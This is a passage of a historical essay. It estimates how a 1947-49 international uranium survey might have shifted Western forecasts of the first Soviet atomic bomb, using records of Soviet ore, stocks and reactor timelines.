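| Uranium left after loading F-1 | 27 to 36 tons | About 250 tons |
| Enough raw uranium for the production reactor | April to December 1949 | Before January 1947 |
| Enough metal | About the same dates, if refining kept pace with supply | January 1948 |
| Earliest bomb, 293 days later | January to October 1950 | October 1948 |

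The Soviet test of 29 August 1949 fell between the two results. An inspector who missed the captured oxide could have arrived at almost the same earliest date as the American analysts, who chose January 1950. Washington would then have thought that Soviet figures had independently confirmed its estimate.

The first calculation depends on the size of the reactor's load. Diakov (2011), in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia*, gives 120 to 130 tons instead of 150, which would make the resulting date five to nine months earlier. The calculation also assumes that the mines would never exceed their 1946 output, but Combine No. 6 and Saxony together supplied about 216 tons in 1947, before losses on the Saxon ore. That would have made up the shortfall by about July 1947, even without the captured oxide.

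October 1948 was the earliest possible date, and the Soviet programme took longer. The production reactor achieved a chain reaction on 10 June 1948 and reached its full power of 100 megawatts 12 days later. According to Diakov, operators irradiated the first fuel for about 100 days, then left it in a cooling pool for another 30 to 40 before chemists began processing it. The chemists produced the first plutonium metal on 16 April 1949.

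Water leaks caused much of the trouble. Each one stopped the reactor for up to ten hours while air dried the graphite, and in January 1949 the leaks became so frequent that the operators shut it down to replace the channel linings. The Soviets tested a bomb 445 days after starting their production reactor, five months longer than the Americans took. A forecaster could not have predicted those five months from a count of uranium, but could have allowed for delays of this kind.

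### A shortage and a timetable

An honest declaration in January 1947 would have listed about 46 tons of very pure uranium at a laboratory in Moscow. That was close to the amount in Fermi's first reactor, so any American analyst would have suspected that Kurchatov had a working reactor or was about to start one. An analyst who applied the American timetable would have predicted a Soviet bomb in August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test.

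The survey could therefore have revealed a uranium shortage, the programme's progress, or both. In January 1947 the Soviet Union had 1,400 tons of reserves, too little to keep several large reactors running for long. It also had 46 tons in F-1 and 250 tons elsewhere, which showed how far the programme had got and that it had enough uranium for the next step. A survey of deposits would have revealed only the shortage, and Washington might reasonably have concluded that it had more time than it did.

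By mid-1948 the most revealing entry would have been the 120 to 150 tons of metal that had left the Moscow region for the Urals. Adding the American interval to the reactor's start date gives the end of March 1949 as the earliest date for a bomb. The uranium accounts would not have included the start date, but a large delivery of finished metal would have shown that it was close. By mid-1949 the interval had run out, and the accounts could no longer help much in dating the bomb, because the remaining work was in the separation plant and the weapons laboratory.

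### Whether reserves set the number and stocks the date

These calculations suggest that uranium reserves limit how many bombs a country can build, while stocks limit how soon it can build the first. The CIA reasoned in much the same way in July 1948, when it responded to higher reserve estimates by raising the number of bombs it expected but did not change the expected date of the first.

The July 1949 estimate also linked the supply of ore to the number of bombs. R. Gordon Arneson explained in his State Department note that the committee had based its forecast for 1957 on 2,500 tons of uranium metal. It assumed that the Soviets would get twice as much plutonium from each ton as the Americans had so far, by leaving the fuel in the reactor longer. Arneson thought the uranium shortage would make the Soviets more willing to take the extra risk. If they did not, their maximum stockpile could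 be as little as half the forecast.

He had guessed correctly. Diakov reports that Kurchatov proposed longer irradiation and also ran the reactor above its design power, at up to 190 megawatts in winter, when the cooling water was colder. In the early 1950s the reactor discharged about 340 tons of fuel a year, containing about 58 kg of plutonium, or 170 grams per ton instead of 100. At this yield, the 784 tons recoverable from the 1947 reserves could have supplied about 22 bombs instead of 13, so reserves alone set only a loose limit on the size of an arsenal.

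The rule about stocks also needs a qualification, because the size of the stock affects the date of the first bomb only until there is enough uranium for the first reactors. The American estimate of June 1947 was already above that amount, at the equivalent of about 436 tons of metal, while the first two reactors needed 196.

The analysts thought that making metal was causing the delay. A survey could have corrected them only by listing ore, oxide and metal separately. A declaration of "300 tons of uranium" would have been lower than their own figure and might have reassured them. If it had also listed 46 tons as already pure enough for a reactor, it would have shown that their date for the first Soviet chain reaction was wrong.

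### Whether better ore data would have moved the forecast

Evidence from 1948 and 1949 suggests that better ore figures would not have been enough for Washington to predict when the first Soviet bomb would be ready. By mid-1949 the CIA's most probable figure for accumulated Soviet uranium, about 1,120 tons of metal, was close to the rough total of 1,200 tons from Soviet and East German records. The agency still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the bomb.

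The estimate reached that total partly through offsetting errors. It put Saxon output far too low, but it put Czechoslovak output at the equivalent of 170 to 212 tons of metal a year, at least twice the 84.1 tons that Ichikawa gives as mined there in 1949. Inspectors at the foreign mines would have corrected both figures, but the date did not depend on them.

A survey might even have supported the CIA's worst forecast about ore, that the Soviets would exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year. Ichikawa cites a Soviet estimate, apparently from the early 1950s, of 1,600 tons of reserves in East Germany, 465 in Czechoslovakia, 90 in Bulgaria and 45 in Poland. If Soviet geologists had given a similar figure for East Germany in 1949, it would have been enough for about two years at that year's output. Wismut kept mining for four decades because its geologists kept finding more ore.

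Ore data could still arguably have changed Washington's estimate of when Moscow would have a bomb. Inspectors in Central Asia would have found Moscow disregarding the cost of its uranium, as Groves had said it would have to. Combine No. 6 received 12 million roubles in the first quarter of 1946, compared with 10 million for the plutonium works in the Urals. According to Ichikawa, Moscow sent out 245 prospecting parties in 1946 and 1947. A government that thought it was many years from a bomb would have had little reason to hurry so much.

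Steury reports that analysts thought the lack of high-grade ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from German scientists and espionage. Proof that Soviet plants could work with very poor ore would have weakened this argument for expecting a long delay. A single visit to the combine would also have given the CIA a good idea of how much of this poor ore the Soviets were using.

But the same visit could have strengthened American engineers' doubts. An executive who already thought Soviet industry incompetent might have taken the ratio of nearly 2,700 tons of ore to each ton of uranium as a sign that the programme was in serious trouble. Overall, the scale of the effort would probably have led the analysts to move their most probable date earlier than 1953, because they had reached that date by adding about three years for delays. It would have had less effect on their earliest date,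 which they based on when they thought the first reactor had started.

Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee might have reacted more strongly, because its forecast of January 1951 rested mainly on the uranium shortage.

A survey that only located Soviet uranium deposits would have added much less, because the Soviet Union had published detailed descriptions of them before Hiroshima. Time reported that D. B. Shimkin of Harvard's Russian Research Center searched this literature and found deposits from Ukraine to far eastern Siberia. Shimkin could not get the grade of the ore or the amount of mining from old journals, so inspectors would have had to supply both.

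### What could have spoiled the count

A small lie about stocks could have changed the survey's result for January 1947. The Soviet Union had about 250 tons outside F-1 and needed 150 for the production reactor, so hiding a little over 100 tons would have made the stock look too small to load it. Soviet physicists had found about that much oxide in a single tannery warehouse at Neustadt am Glewe. Moscow could have made itself look further from a bomb than it was by leaving one such warehouse out of its declaration.

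The Americans had some means of catching an omission like this. They had emptied most of the Stassfurt store and could have compared what they took with German and Belgian records of what had been there. The comparison might have shown that a few hundred tons were missing, but not whether the Soviets had found them. Some uranium lay undiscovered in Germany until 1949, so a gap in the records would not have proved that the Soviets were lying.

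Closing the foreign mines to inspectors would also have distorted the findings. An honest declaration of stocks would still have included ore already in the Soviet Union, and the earliest date for January 1947 would have been the same. But inspectors would have been much less able to foresee later supplies. *Uranium production in Eastern Europe and its environmental impact* credits Eastern Europe with about two-thirds of Soviet uranium over the decades.

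An early survey would have missed the deposits that nobody had yet found, including the largest fields and most of the uranium that Wismut later mined. It would also have listed some deposits that turned out to be worth less than geologists had hoped. Ichikawa reports that the Soviets found 55 deposits between 1943 and 1955, of which 39 were small, and had struck ten of them off the register by 1955. The survey's errors would have badly distorted a forecast of the 1960 arsenal but would hardly have mattered for the first bomb.

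Time was probably the biggest obstacle. Under *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*'s plan, the Atomic Development Authority would exist only after governments had ratified a charter. It would then have had to hire geologists, agree on access and begin work across a continent. Even willing governments were slow. In 1946 Australia's prime minister, Ben Chifley, told his Commonwealth colleagues that his government still hoped to survey its thorium more carefully. Soviet prospectors, who needed no visas or interpreters, did not find the large fields until the 1950s.

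The UN commission issued its detailed rules for surveys in September 1947. If governments had moved quickly, agreeing on a treaty by the end of that year and ratifying it during 1948, inspectors could have started at the beginning of 1949. Washington might then have received figures for declared stocks within months, but a proper geological survey would have come after the Soviet test. Washington could have had the January 1947 figures in time only if the Soviets had declared their stocks before any treaty existed.

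### What Moscow would have learned in return

The United States and its partners would also have had to declare their uranium. In his December 1945 letter, Groves (1945) asked for the highest secrecy for the Trust's findings, to keep them from other countries and from Americans who might profit from them. Moscow would have learned from a reciprocal survey that the Trust group had a 97% share of current output, but also that the Trust saw no possibility of controlling everything. Groves added that geologists thought there was probably undiscovered uranium in places including China and Manchuria. Moscow could have used that advice, since both bordered the Soviet Union.

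The more sensitive discovery would have been that the Americans were worried about ore too. In 1947 Truman asked whether the raw-materials position had improved. David Lilienthal, by then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, answered that imports from Belgium and elsewhere were "not in good shape". The Belgian miners, whose mine in the Congo Washington depended on, had reported that they needed to sink another shaft and that deliveries might fall quite low. Lilienthal was not sure they were right and hoped to check, according to the record the State Department later published.

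American officials had told very few people about these arrangements. In early 1947 the members of Lilienthal's commission warned a British diplomat that the law required them to disclose their raw-materials activities to the Joint Committee of Congress, and that they might have to do so soon. According to the State Department's record, the committee had not yet met with them. If Moscow had accepted a quick exchange of figures in 1946, Soviet officials could have learned about the Trust's purchases before the congressmen responsible for atomic energy did.

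The exchange might still have favoured Washington. Donald Maclean, Moscow's agent at the British embassy, may already have passed on much of what the Trust would have declared, while Washington had no comparable source on Soviet stocks. Moscow might have gained most from the shared methods for treating poor ore, which would have helped Combine No. 6 more than a list of mines in the Congo.

### How Washington might have responded

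Evidence of a shortage would have encouraged patience. In the summer of 1947 the secretaries of state, war and the navy met to discuss atomic control and felt that the United States should take no initiative at the UN for the time being, according to minutes published by the State Department. A CIA historian quoted by Steury says the agency's analysts were also telling the government that Soviet moves were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. Reserves of 1,400 tons would have fitted this view, but the discovery of a working reactor and fuel for a much larger one would have been a good reason to reconsider it.

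American negotiators could also have used the shortage to bargain harder. Lilienthal's board thought American precautions should depend partly on the "earnestness" of other governments. Baruch's team, knowing that the Soviets needed ore, might have insisted on international ownership of the mines before it named any date for the plants. It could also have offered a share of the world's uranium as an inducement. But a negotiator who knew about the stocks would have realised in January 1947 that the monopoly might last only another 21 months, which left little time to wait for better terms.

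Tighter purchasing would have continued a policy that Washington already had. The State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*, a list of thirty documents from 1946, includes a British memorandum on how the allies should allocate their materials. Another State Department paper records that in 1947 American officials hoped to move most of the British stockpile to North America and cut Britain's supply to what it was using. That December Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the British and Canadians that raw materials were of "real and urgent importance" to the United States, according to the State Department's minutes.

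The Americans wanted this uranium for their own reactors, but buying more of it would have done little to slow the Soviet programme, because Soviet ore came from Central Asia, Saxony and Jáchymov, where the Trust could not bid. At most, the survey might have hurried Washington into securing Sweden's low-grade deposits before Moscow showed an interest. If the declarations had shown plenty of oxide but little metal, refining equipment and chemicals would have been a better target. The Americans tried to spoil the calcium from Bitterfeld in 1948, and a stock count could have given them a reason to start a year earlier.

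Some Americans might have talked about preventive war. In January 1946 Groves argued in a paper on the future of the army that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country outside its firm alliances make atomic weapons. If such a country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. This policy was hypothetical, and none of the thirty titles from 1946 refers to an attack on Soviet atomic plants. There is no good evidence that officials connected the search for ore with plans for war.

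Officials on either side of such an argument could have used the findings. An opponent of an attack could have cited the 13 bombs' worth of poor ore to argue that there was no hurry. A supporter could have pointed to the uranium in F-1, which showed that the programme was well under way and could be located in Moscow. Arneson noted in 1949 that American military planners gave priority to being safe and assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. The planners would probably have prepared for October 1948, even if the CIA had continued to call a much later date more likely.
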